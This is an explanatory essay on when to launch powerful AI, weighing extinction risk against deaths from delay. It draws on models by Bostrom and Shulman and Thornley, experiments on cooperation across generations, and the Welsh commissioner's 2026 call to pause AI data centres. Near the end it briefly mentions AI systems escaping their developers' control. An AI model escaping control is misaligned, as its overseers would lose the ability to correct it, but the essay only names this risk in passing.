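Suppose a government can allow a powerful AI now or a year from now. If the AI works, everyone then alive reaches a good outcome, with cures for ageing and most diseases. If it fails, humanity dies out. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, and they would miss the good outcome if the government waited. This simplified example counts only how many people reach a good outcome and ignores how long or how well they live.

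The delay benefits the living as a group if it saves more of them from extinction than die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Those ordinary deaths number 62 million, about 0.76 percent of the living, so the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points. If the AI is already quite dangerous, a slightly smaller cut is enough, because some of the 62 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If we also count 100 billion future people, fewer than would be born in 800 years at today's birth rate, the group that gains from lower risk grows to 108 billion. The delay still loses 62 million people to ordinary death, so a cut of about 0.06 percentage points is enough.

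A year of safety work suits everyone if it cuts the risk by 2 points and nobody if it cuts it by 0.01 points, so the conflict is over reductions between those two sizes.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and 0.76 percent of living people die each year. Living people would choose to go ahead after 10 years, when the risk would be 7 percent. If the 100 billion future people also counted, it would be best to wait 37 years, until the risk was 0.4 percent. By then, almost a quarter of the people alive at the start would have died.

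Delaying AI would also do some harm to future people if AI could protect them from other dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3 percent over the next century. If AI would remove that risk immediately, each year without it adds about 0.03 percentage points to both thresholds, raising them to 0.79 and 0.09 percent.

Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) added pauses to Jones's model. An error in his code made it return answers that were not the best available, and in August 2025 he posted a correction in which pausing was sometimes optimal.

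### Bostrom's two papers

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) supposed that humanity might spread through the surrounding galaxies, where some 10 trillion stars could each support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in spreading loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. Extinction would lose far more, because galaxies last for billions of years and even a million-year delay would lose only a small fraction of that future. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a year of delay would be justified if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a point, far less than the 0.06 points in the example.

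This conclusion follows from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of welfare, so a happy life that never begins is a loss. Bostrom saw that people who care only about those already alive would have to weigh speed against safety, because the living may die of old age before a safe technology reaches them. Future people barely count on that view, since nearly every policy changes who will be born.

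In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence at once would raise their life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 more years averages 42 years. If AI added only 20 years to the 40 they have left, the risk would have to be below 33 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

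At a 97 percent risk, the average comes entirely from a 3 percent chance of very long lives. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He allows for this with a risk aversion of 0.26, taken from health economics. It applies to years of life, whereas Jones's figures apply to consumption. In the simplest version of the model, this would lower the highest acceptable risk only to about 93 percent.

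Bostrom then lets the launch wait while safety improves. If *p* is the starting risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m* the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *n* the death rate after it, the best delay is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)]

or zero if that is negative. The middle column of the table applies his formula to a starting risk of 20 percent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay with Bostrom's death rate (2.5 percent) | Best delay with today's death rate (0.76 percent) |
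|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, so the longest delays fall in the middle.

The right-hand column uses the same formula with a different death rate. Bostrom gives people 40 more years on average by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. By his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about 0.76 percent, because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. His model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. The correction goes slightly too far for long delays, since today's people will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, if risk falls by 10 percent a year, the correction lengthens the wait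 from months to about a decade, without counting any future people.

A more detailed version of the model also supports some waiting. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a nearly finished system to test, then slow as they solve the easier problems. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years. If tests along the way give mixed results, the best plan is to set a rule for when to launch instead of a fixed date.

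He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that exempted national security, as the EU's AI Act does, could push AI work into the military. A pause might also never end, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a little longer. That would harm future people too, who would never get AI's benefits.

The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and expect to live for decades. The people who control a launch may be willing to take more risk than any of these groups. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. For this reason, Binder warned that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.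 An AI company's founders have an even stronger reason to launch early than the selfish actors in his model, because they would also collect much of the profit and glory.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection doesn't depend on future generations, since he is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom claims less than Haggstrom suggests. In a note on a forum copy of the paper, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the choice with future generations included, but left that out because the paper was already so long. The paper therefore doesn't settle which launch date would be best all things considered.

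### Does prevention need future people at all?

All these models estimate the point at which the interests of living people and future people diverge. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments are far from that point, because a government that applied its ordinary cost-benefit rules to the interests of people alive today would spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

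They start from Ord's estimates, which imply about a 17 percent chance over the next century of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. That gives an American roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in one during the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, which they expect to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

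That cut would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit comes to $1.27 trillion. If the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, the benefit is still worth $646 billion when discounted at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that federal agencies normally use. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so their share is $517 billion. With a cut of 0.5 points, a standard value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

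The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is their assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for which they have no data. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that might be ours, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. If it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, it would fail their own conservative test.

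The package is also mostly about pandemics. Of about $320 billion in itemized spending, about $300 billion would go to biological threats and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. But on the same assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself on its own if it cut the risk by just 0.0015 percentage points, or 1.5 chances in 100,000.

If they are right, governments neglect AI risk mainly because living people free-ride on one another. Bringing future people into the argument could even backfire. A policy that treated the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss would demand huge sacrifices from the living for tiny cuts in risk, as the 10-million-year figure in *Astronomical Waste* suggests, and voters would remove any government that tried it.

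Shulman and Thornley add that such a policy would reduce existential risk only a little more than theirs, because the cheapest measures provide most of the reduction and later ones overlap with them. In their example, one measure halves the chance that an engineered germ spreads, and another halves the chance that a spreading germ ends civilization. Either measure alone cuts a 1 percent risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

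Their argument is convincing for research, inspections and better laboratories, which cost money but don't delay a cure. It covers much less of the case for slowing AI down. They acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of technologies that would lengthen their lives. By the test in the delay example, a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same reduction they expect from their whole package, would not be worthwhile for living people alone, but it would be if the 100 billion future people also counted.

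### Children and discounting

Young people have nearly the same interest in waiting as people not yet born. In rich countries, a healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying within the year. If she considers only her own chance of reaching a good outcome, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by about 0.07 percentage points. That is close to the 0.06 points needed when humanity is counted as including 100 billion future people. Someone in her eighties with a 5 percent chance of dying that year would need a cut of nearly 5 points. A government that gave proper weight to children and young adults would therefore partly protect future people, at least while those children stayed young.

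Concern for family blurs the difference between what older and younger people want, since a grandmother may want AI delayed for her grandson's sake. Bostrom replies that the grandson may want it sooner for her sake, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

Few of today's children will live past 2120, so harm after that date will fall almost entirely on people who do not yet exist. Government accounting also discounts harm more the later it occurs. The table gives the present value of $1 trillion of harm at discount rates that US agencies use.

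| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 100 years | Harm in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $820 billion | $138 billion | $19 billion |
| 3 percent | $744 billion | $52 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 7 percent | $508 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.3 million |

At 7 percent, a government should refuse to spend $2 million today to prevent a trillion dollars of harm in 200 years.

Agencies discount future benefits and harms because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere, and because people prefer to have good things sooner. The first reason works for damage that a richer future could repair, but investment returns cannot compensate people for extinction. The second concerns when people want good things in their own lives, and it is hard to see why that preference should make a stranger's death in 2226 matter less.

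Discounting can also make the living more careful. A person who discounts the future cares less about living for 1,400 years, so she has less reason to risk the years just ahead. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to more than two and a half years. The effect can reverse if AI would make life much better as well as longer, because an impatient person then wants the better life soon.

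Governments can still give future people some weight by counting what living people would pay on their behalf. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay and want governments to include it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, where a few survivors of a catastrophe could start again. Shulman and Thornley find some encouragement in a survey by other researchers. Only 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, but the figure rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted them to think about the long term, and to 77 percent when they were also told to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today. Respondents didn't have to pay anything to agree with that judgment, so the survey is weak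 evidence that they would pay even $5 a year.

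## Experiments on cooperation with people who come later

An experiment can be a more demanding test than a survey, because researchers can pay people real money and see whether they give some of it up for people who come later. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) did this with a game in which one group can take so much that every later group gets nothing.

### The intergenerational goods game

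Five players form a group, which the researchers call a generation, and share a pool of 100 units. Each player takes between 0 and 20 units, worth 5 cents each. If the group takes 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next group of five. If it takes more, the pool stays empty permanently. After each group there is an 80 percent chance that another will follow, so a game lasts five groups on average.

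An equal share of the safe amount is 10 units, or 50 cents, while a player who takes 20 units earns a dollar. A player who holds back therefore gives up half of what she could have earned, and she gets nothing in return because the people she helps play after she has left. If every group stops at 50 units, all the groups together earn 250 units on average, compared with 100 if the first group takes everything.

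The players were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They received 50 cents for taking part, plus whatever they earned in the game. The researchers started 20 pools under each of seven sets of rules and recruited 3,065 players. Many joined groups whose pool was already empty, so they had nothing to decide.

When players decided alone, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, but only four of the 20 groups that went first left a full pool for the next group. No fourth group received a full pool.

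Other groups used median voting. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, the middle proposal when ranked by size. All 20 of these pools survived until their games ended. In a third arrangement, partial voting, three of the five players had to follow the vote and the other two took what they liked.

| Who decides | Most the group can safely take | Chance of another group | First groups that left a full pool | All groups that left a full pool |
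|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 50 | 80 percent | 4 of 20 | 6 of 96 (6 percent) |
| Vote binding three of five | 50 | 80 percent | 14 of 20 | 32 of 99 (32 percent) |
| Vote binding all five | 50 | 80 percent | 20 of 20 | 74 of 74 (100 percent) |
| Vote binding all five | 40 | 80 percent | 20 of 20 | 97 of 120 (81 percent) |
| Vote binding all five | 30 | 80 percent | 19 of 20 | 65 of 92 (71 percent) |
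| Vote binding all five | 50 | 70 percent | 19 of 20 | 67 of 71 (94 percent) |
| Vote binding all five | 50 | 60 percent | 19 of 20 | 54 of 61 (89 percent) |

The last column counts a group that inherited an empty pool as a failure, so one greedy group can cause several failures. Without a vote, 70 of the 96 groups inherited an empty pool. Of the other 26, six (23 percent) left the pool full.

The last four rows made cooperation harder. With a limit of 30, for example, an equal share is only 6 units, so each player gives up 14 of a possible 20, and yet 71 percent of groups still left a full pool. (Two tables in the paper's supplement attach the results of these rows to different rules. The version above follows the paper's text and is the only one that gives whole numbers of groups.)

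### Why a binding vote preserved the pool

Voting would have achieved nothing if everyone had been selfish. Even selfish players vote for a limit on everyone in an ordinary shared-pool game, because they benefit from one another's restraint. Here the benefit goes to the next group, so a selfish player proposes 20. Similarly, self-interested voters could support AI rules that protect living people, but rules whose benefits all come later need a majority willing to make sacrifices for other people.

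Most players were willing to limit what they took, and the vote let them restrain the rest. Suppose three players want to take 10 units each and two want 20. If they decide alone, they take 70 units in total and destroy the pool. Under the vote, each player gets the median of 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool refills.

The vote also reassured players who would hold back only if others did. When players decide alone, someone who takes only 10 units gives up 50 cents even if another player then empties the pool. When the vote binds everyone, she gives up money only if the whole group holds back, so nobody in her own group can waste her sacrifice, although a later group still could. Under voting, 88 percent of players proposed 10 units or fewer, while 68 percent took that little when deciding alone.

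A simplified calculation separates the two effects. It assumes that every willing player chooses 10 units, every unwilling player chooses 20, and players choose independently. The table gives the chance that one group leaves a full pool.

| Who decides | 68 percent of players willing | 88 percent willing |
|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 14.5 percent | 52.8 percent |
| Vote binding three of five | 35.1 percent | 74.4 percent |
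| Vote binding all five | 80.9 percent | 98.6 percent |

With the same players, a binding vote raises a group's chance of success from about 15 to 80.9 percent, purely by restraining the minority. The extra willingness then raises it to 98.6 percent. Because every group in the sequence has to succeed, this second increase raises the chance of five successes in a row from 35 to 93 percent.

### Rules that bind only some players

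In the partial voting game, a single free player could empty the pool. If the three voters settled on 10 units each and the free players took 10 and 20, the total was 60. The voters could have made up for two free players who each took 20, but only by proposing 3 units each. They would have had to guess that this was necessary and accept 15 cents each while the free players took a dollar each.

Hauser and colleagues also simulated longer games by drawing repeatedly on the players' real choices. After 15 groups, 1.5 percent of pools survived under partial voting and 84 percent under full voting. They concluded that a vote has to bind everyone, and compared partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets only for richer countries. Their results also suggest that partial rules can delay a pool's collapse, though they rarely prevent it. Binding three of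 the five players raised the number of first groups that left a full pool from four to 14.

AI rules that bind only some companies or states might fail in the same way, depending on how the harm arises. If any one developer could cause a catastrophe, a developer not bound by the rules is in the position of the free player. This may be even worse than in the game, because other companies cannot offset a rival's dangerous system by being extra careful with their own. By contrast, each company that follows a rule against fraud or deepfakes reduces the total harm somewhat, whatever its competitors do.

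Who is exempt also matters. The FRONTIER Act bill covers only developers that train models above a certain size. In the game, this would be like exempting a player who could never take more than 8 units, which does no damage. But if smaller models become capable of causing a catastrophe, the exempt developers would be like players who can empty the pool, and Congress or a regulator would have to notice and lower the threshold.

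The researchers chose the free players at random. Companies and governments choose where to operate and what to sign, so those that most want to avoid a rule may stay outside it. A partial AI rule might therefore do worse than partial voting did. But a company may also follow a strict state's law everywhere to avoid running two systems, whereas voters in the game had no similar way to extend their restraint to the free players.

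A lack of reassurance could also weaken support for the rule among the companies it binds. A company can object that its own caution is pointless while a competitor in another state or in China carries on. It could honestly say this whether it would gladly hold back if others did or had never wanted a rule. Extending the rule to the competitor would answer the objection and show which kind of company had made it.

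### Repeating the game with an uncertain limit

FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one replication of the 2014 study. Camerer and colleagues repeated the study in a 2018 project on social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, and found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game and made it more like AI policy by hiding the exact limit from some players. The limit was always 40 units, but in half the pools, players knew only that it was between 30 and 50. There was a 70 percent chance that another group would follow. In total, 415 people made decisions.

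| What players knew about the limit | Groups without a vote that left a full pool | Groups with a vote that left a full pool |
|---|---|---|
| It was 40 | 2 of 12 (16.7 percent) | 28 of 32 (87.5 percent) |
| It was between 30 and 50 | 3 of 13 (23.1 percent) | 22 of 26 (84.6 percent) |

These figures leave out groups that inherited an empty pool, so the 16.7 percent should be compared with 23 percent in the 2014 study, not with 6 percent. As in 2014, voting made a large difference.

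The effect of uncertainty is less clear. The experiment had so few groups that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and simulations based on the players' choices suggest there was one. In the simulations, uncertainty lowered the share of groups that left a full pool from 90 to 78 percent with voting and from 19 to 8 percent without it. Players who didn't know the limit were less likely to take 8 units, the equal share of 40. More of them took 6 or fewer, which would be safe even if the limit was 30, or exactly 10, which would be safe only if it was 50. People who disagree about how much AI risk is tolerable may split in a similar way.

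The researchers also applied the median rule to the choices of people who had decided alone. When players knew the limit, this raised survival only from 19 to 33 percent, so most of the benefit of voting came from players choosing differently when they voted. When players didn't know the limit, the rule alone raised survival from 8 to 56 percent, so most of the benefit came from restraining the minority. Each estimate reuses the choices of 60 or 65 people, so the contribution of each effect is only roughly known.

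Reassurance about others' choices does not fully explain why people chose differently when they voted. Balmford and colleagues asked players what they expected the others in their group to do. They estimated that players with the same expectations proposed about three units less when voting than they took when deciding alone.

One possible reason is that being generous costs less in a vote. A player who takes 10 units on her own gives up 50 cents for certain. In the 2014 game, a vote for 10 cost her money only if it changed the median, which required the other four players to split evenly between 10 and 20. If 88 percent of players are willing to vote for 10, an even split happens about 7 percent of the time, so a generous vote costs between 3 and 4 cents on average. In a national election, one vote is far less likely to decide the outcome. People might therefore vote for AI rules that protect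 future people even if they would never pay extra for a safer product. This would help future people if a vote decides the matter.

### Future Design

Median voting counts people's existing preferences, but some experiments try to change those preferences, or at least what people think about when they decide. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues gave some players a 50 percent chance of inheriting the pool themselves. These players cooperated more, except when they also heard recordings of people chatting. The researchers suggest that the noise made players imagine a large group, in which they and their descendants would be less likely to benefit. If they are right, even an irrelevant reminder of how many other people there are can weaken the effect of a personal stake.

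Future Design, a research programme led by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, asks some participants to speak as members of a future generation, and gives no participant a stake of their own. It tries to bring out what Saijo (2018), in *Bequeathing Sustainable Natural Environments and Sustainable Societies to Future Generations*, calls "futurability", the capacity to become happier by giving up something now so that later people can live better.

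In a laboratory experiment reported in *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) had groups of three students choose between more money for themselves and better prospects for the groups after them. In some groups, one member was assigned to act as a deputy for future generations. According to *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021), groups with a deputy chose more sustainably. The same paper describes field experiments in which Shahrier and colleagues ran the game with the general public in urban and rural Bangladesh.

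A deputy could change a group's choice by persuading the others or simply by casting her own vote. Suppose a group decides by majority and each ordinary member has a 40 percent chance of favouring the sustainable option. Three ordinary members would choose it 35 percent of the time. If a deputy who always favours it replaces one of them, the figure rises to 64 percent, even if she never speaks. A commissioner for future generations who can speak but not vote could reproduce the deputy's effect only if it came from persuasion.

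Several Japanese local governments have tried Future Design. In the northern Japanese town of Yahaba, researchers organized workshops in which some residents formed imaginary future groups and negotiated the town's plans with groups representing the present. The researchers and their colleagues report that imaginary future groups come up with more innovative plans than present-day groups, and that thinking about how later people would benefit makes it possible to propose measures that burden current residents.

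It is hard to know how much weight to give these reports, because residents asked to speak for the future are likely to favour it simply because that is their assigned role. A stronger test would compare the budgets these towns passed several years later with those of similar towns that held ordinary meetings. Tasaki and Kameyama (2024), in *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance*, note that relatively few studies assess which attempts to secure fairness between generations have succeeded.

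Tasaki and Kameyama summarize a Japanese survey by Toshiaki Hiromitsu that compared arguments for considering future generations. Respondents were more persuaded by the arguments that they should avoid harming later people, that the world should survive, and that each generation writes a chapter in a shared novel. They found appeals to equality or to the greatest total welfare less persuasive. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* makes the welfare argument, so a deputy for future generations who relied on his figures might persuade few people.

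### How far the results apply to AI policy

Players in the 2014 game who took an equal share of the safe amount gave up only 50 cents under most rules and 70 cents under the strictest limit, whereas an AI rule might cost a company $100 million or delay a patient's cure. People sometimes sacrifice more. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, cites an American study in which participants gave an average of $225 from a $450 windfall to a charity fighting climate change, and only 6 percent gave nothing. But giving away half of a windfall is easier than giving up income people already depend on.

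The later groups were also made up of online workers who were already alive and just happened to join the game afterwards. A player could easily picture someone like herself opening the page and finding an empty pool. It is harder to picture the situation of somebody born in 2150.

The players knew that taking too much would ruin the pool, and even when they didn't know the exact limit, they knew the range it lay in. In AI policy, people disagree about whether such a limit exists, and a company that wants to go faster can honestly argue that it doesn't. Whatever the players took was also lost to the next group, whereas AI built today might make later people richer and healthier. As in Jones's models, restraint by a living majority would not always help future people.

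The largest gap between the game and politics may be that nobody in the game could lobby. The players had equal stakes and equal votes, and they could not contact one another. Median voting also ignores how strongly people feel. If three players propose 10, a player who proposes 20 because she badly wants the money has no more effect on the result than one who mildly prefers 11. In politics, people with strong feelings and large stakes donate, advertise and hire lawyers. A commentary published by Evonomics, an economics website, discusses two possible reasons why American environmental policy falls short of the players' results. People may care less when the stakes are real, or wealth may influence politics in ways that the experiment ruled out. The game's results cannot show which explanation is right. A version that let one player earn a hundred times as much as the others, and spend some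 of it on messages to them before the vote, would begin to test the effect of wealth.

Voters usually choose representatives instead of setting policy themselves. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment by Milinski and others as evidence that elected representatives can lower cooperation. They also point out that democracy may arise mostly in societies where people already cooperate, so experiments that impose a vote on strangers could overstate the effect of voting.

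Hauser and colleagues also looked outside the game, comparing 128 countries. More democratic countries scored higher on an index of sustainable energy policy, and differences in democracy scores accounted for 36 percent of the variation. The index also rewards secure and affordable energy, which benefits people alive today, but the link held for the environmental part alone. It also held after the researchers controlled for income, corruption and other factors, though they acknowledge that it is only a correlation.

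Hauser also suggests using AI systems in such experiments, either as players that cooperate with humans or as designers that search for rules under which humans cooperate more. He warns that the energy these systems consume could burden later generations. A system that learned its rules from these games would have to be tested against lobbying before a government relied on it, because the players in the games never faced any.

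## Wales: a commissioner for future generations and the AI data centres

Participants in the Future Design experiments spoke for later generations during a game or workshop. Wales, a country of about 3.2 million people within the United Kingdom, has had an official who does this full time since 2016, the Future Generations Commissioner. The office is a guardian body, which means its job is to defend the interests of future people. The commissioner can speak for them but has no vote, and so has to persuade those who do. In November 2026 the current commissioner, Derek Walker, tried to persuade the Welsh Government to stop approving AI data centres until it had rules for them.

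### The duty and the office

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* puts its main duty on public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and the environmental regulator, Natural Resources Wales. Each body must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven goals, then take "all reasonable steps" to meet those objectives. The goals are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, and to have cohesive communities and a thriving culture and Welsh language.

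Public bodies must also try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. This means they have to balance short-term and long-term needs, consider how their objectives affect one another, involve the people concerned, look for ways to work with other bodies, and try to prevent problems. But the Act doesn't rank the seven goals. A data centre may bring jobs but use up water, so two officials could both apply the Act honestly and disagree about it.

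The Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. They also fund the office from taxes. It has had a few dozen staff and roughly £1.5 million a year, or about 50 pence per resident. But the government that acts as the office's patron is also the one the commissioner most often has to criticize.

Part 3 of the Act lets the commissioner advise public bodies, carry out research and publish a report before each Senedd election on how public bodies should improve. Those bodies must take the report into account when they set their objectives. The commissioner can also formally review a public body, require it to hand over information and recommend changes. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, used this power to review public procurement and the Welsh Government's own working methods.

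Suppose a formal review recommends that a council publish a study of water use before it approves any more data centres. Under section 22 of the Act, the council must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendation unless it decides on an alternative or is satisfied that it has a good reason not to, and the council itself judges whether the reason is good enough. It must publish its response whatever it decides, including its reasons if it refuses.

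Section 22 applies only to recommendations from formal reviews. A public body can ignore the commissioner's ordinary advice without explaining why. The Act gives the commissioner no power to veto a decision, fine anyone or stop a project, and it puts no duty on private developers.

### The call for a pause

On 21 November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres until Wales had national guidance and safeguards. Stephen Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, listed what he wanted these to include:

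- guidance on how the Act applies to data centres
- public assessments of their effects on water, energy, land, wildlife, equality and local infrastructure
- a count of the combined climate and resource costs of all the projects
- early involvement of local communities
- a plan that fits data centres to the growth of renewable energy and the electricity grid
- skilled jobs, work for local suppliers and a fair spread of the benefits
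- planning that stops data centres competing with residents and public services
- a look at whether nearby buildings could use the waste heat

Walker also published a Beaufort Research poll in which 66 percent of people in Wales were concerned about the effect of AI data centres on natural resources such as water and energy, with 29 percent very concerned and 37 percent fairly concerned. The poll doesn't show how many people would support a pause or give up jobs to get one. The opinions in it are those of living people, as are those of the two school pupils, aged 14 and 15, who spoke in favour of the pause. Many living people already shared Walker's concern about water and energy.

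The Welsh Government, run since May 2026 by the nationalist party Plaid Cymru, neither accepted nor explicitly rejected the pause. It replied that it was writing a planning policy for data centres and would publish an update with the main principles before the end of the year. It said that existing planning and environmental rules provided "robust checks and balances" in the meantime.

Walker had raised his concerns with ministers directly, apparently without a formal review, so section 22 did not oblige them to give reasons. He could still open a review of how they apply the Act to data centres. If he then recommended a pause, ministers would have to accept the recommendation or explain publicly why they had not.

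The countryside charity CPRW backed the pause about a week later. But on 2 December Adam Price, the minister for enterprise and energy, announced that the government was discussing another data centre, at a former opencast coal mine at Nant Helen, as Shipton reported in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*. The Welsh and UK governments had together allocated more than £70 million to a railway testing centre there, which had failed to attract private investors. A data centre might salvage something from that project, and ministers evidently did not want to wait for the new policy before exploring the idea. The announcement did not strictly go against Walker's request, because talks with an investor are not planning approval.

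Ten days before his call, ministers had used a much stronger power when the planning minister "called in" an application for a data centre at Llanrumney in Cardiff. This means that Welsh ministers will decide the application themselves. Cardiff Council's planners had recommended approval, and councillors were due to meet less than 24 hours later. The council owned the site, a park-and-ride, and had agreed to sell it to the developer. The ministers' reasons included possible conflict with national policy on transport, energy and flood risk, and the level of public controversy (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff ‘called in’ by Welsh Government*).

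One local councillor who had fought the plan for 11 months said that it went against the Act. His campaign may have influenced the minister, but her power to intervene came from ordinary planning law from 1990. Anglesey's planners did not need a commissioner either when they refused an AI data centre at Amlwch in April. Their reason was that the developer had not shown it would avoid harming the landscape, wildlife and neighbours, according to Nation.Cymru's *AI data centre plan rejected amid fears over ‘harm’ to residents* (2026).

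### Which government decides what

The UK government wants data centres built quickly. In its AI Growth Zones, it offers developers faster access to electricity and help with planning. Wales has two of these zones, one in the north, on Anglesey and in Gwynedd, and one in the south, along the M4 motorway between Newport and Bridgend. *Data centres in Wales* (Woodgate, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd, explains how the UK and Welsh governments divide the relevant powers.

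| Decision | Who makes it | Does the Act's duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Local council, or Welsh ministers if they call it in | Yes |
| Welsh planning policy | Welsh ministers | Yes |
| Pollution permits | Natural Resources Wales | Yes |
| Choice of AI Growth Zones | UK government | No |
| Priority for grid connections | UK government and the electricity system operator | No |
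| National security and cyber security | UK government | No |

The Welsh Government could therefore use the planning system to carry out the pause, at least for a while, even though the UK Government chose the zones. But it has no specific policy on data centres to apply yet, because Welsh planning policy does not mention them, unlike the equivalent documents in England and Scotland.

Wales had 154 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2024. Senedd Research's shorter article on the briefing lists five developments that total about 1,450 megawatts, with two in Cardiff and one each in Newport, Bridgend and Anglesey. The UK government expects £10 billion of investment and at least 5,000 jobs in the southern zone, but the job figure includes temporary posts, and a finished data centre needs few permanent staff.

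In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" and that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). On 28 October his government published the Data Centre Covenant, which offers help with grid connections to "strategic" data centres that meet tests on energy costs, community benefits, the environment, jobs and security. Several of these tests resemble Walker's conditions. The main difference is that Walker wants guidance before any more approvals, while the UK government is offering help with grid connections to developers who promise to behave well.

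Welsh ministers can also help a developer under the new system by sponsoring its project. *The Data Centre Covenant* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that a project needs a sponsor to get priority on the grid, and that a devolved government can be one. *Data Centres, SMRs and the challenge for Plaid* (Wilkinson-Dix, 2026) warns that each data centre that gets priority may delay a housing development, school or hospital. Sponsoring a data centre is the sort of decision the Act should apply to, because Welsh ministers would be making it.

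### What the conditions leave out

Walker's conditions cover the building and what it consumes. None concerns the AI systems that will run inside, including whether they could escape their developers' control or help someone make a weapon. He acknowledged that "Wales cannot determine the global direction of AI", and the powers most relevant to those risks, including national security, belong to the UK government.

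Like the limits that American voters approved, a Welsh pause would do little to reduce those risks indirectly, because a company could train the same model elsewhere. Most of the computing in AI data centres goes into training, according to Woodgate, and training does not need to happen near the model's users. Welsh rivers and farmland would still benefit. The effect on the climate would depend on where the company went, since a data centre on a coal-powered grid would emit more than one in Wales supplied by wind or nuclear power. The Act's goal of a "globally responsible Wales" gives the commissioner a reason to consider this effect.

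The office has mostly treated AI as a matter of skills, fairness and public services. Its strategy, *Cymru Can*, notes that almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills and that automation is a greater threat to the jobs of women and younger people. The commissioner's 2025 report asked for a commission on AI, one of nine recommendations about the economy among its 50, according to a reader's summary under Stephen Price's article. In January 2026 the previous Welsh Government said in its answer to Senedd written question WQ98006 that a new Strategic AI Advisory Group would advise on using AI responsibly and on AI's environmental effects. A commission with a broad enough remit could also consider how a catastrophe would affect future people.

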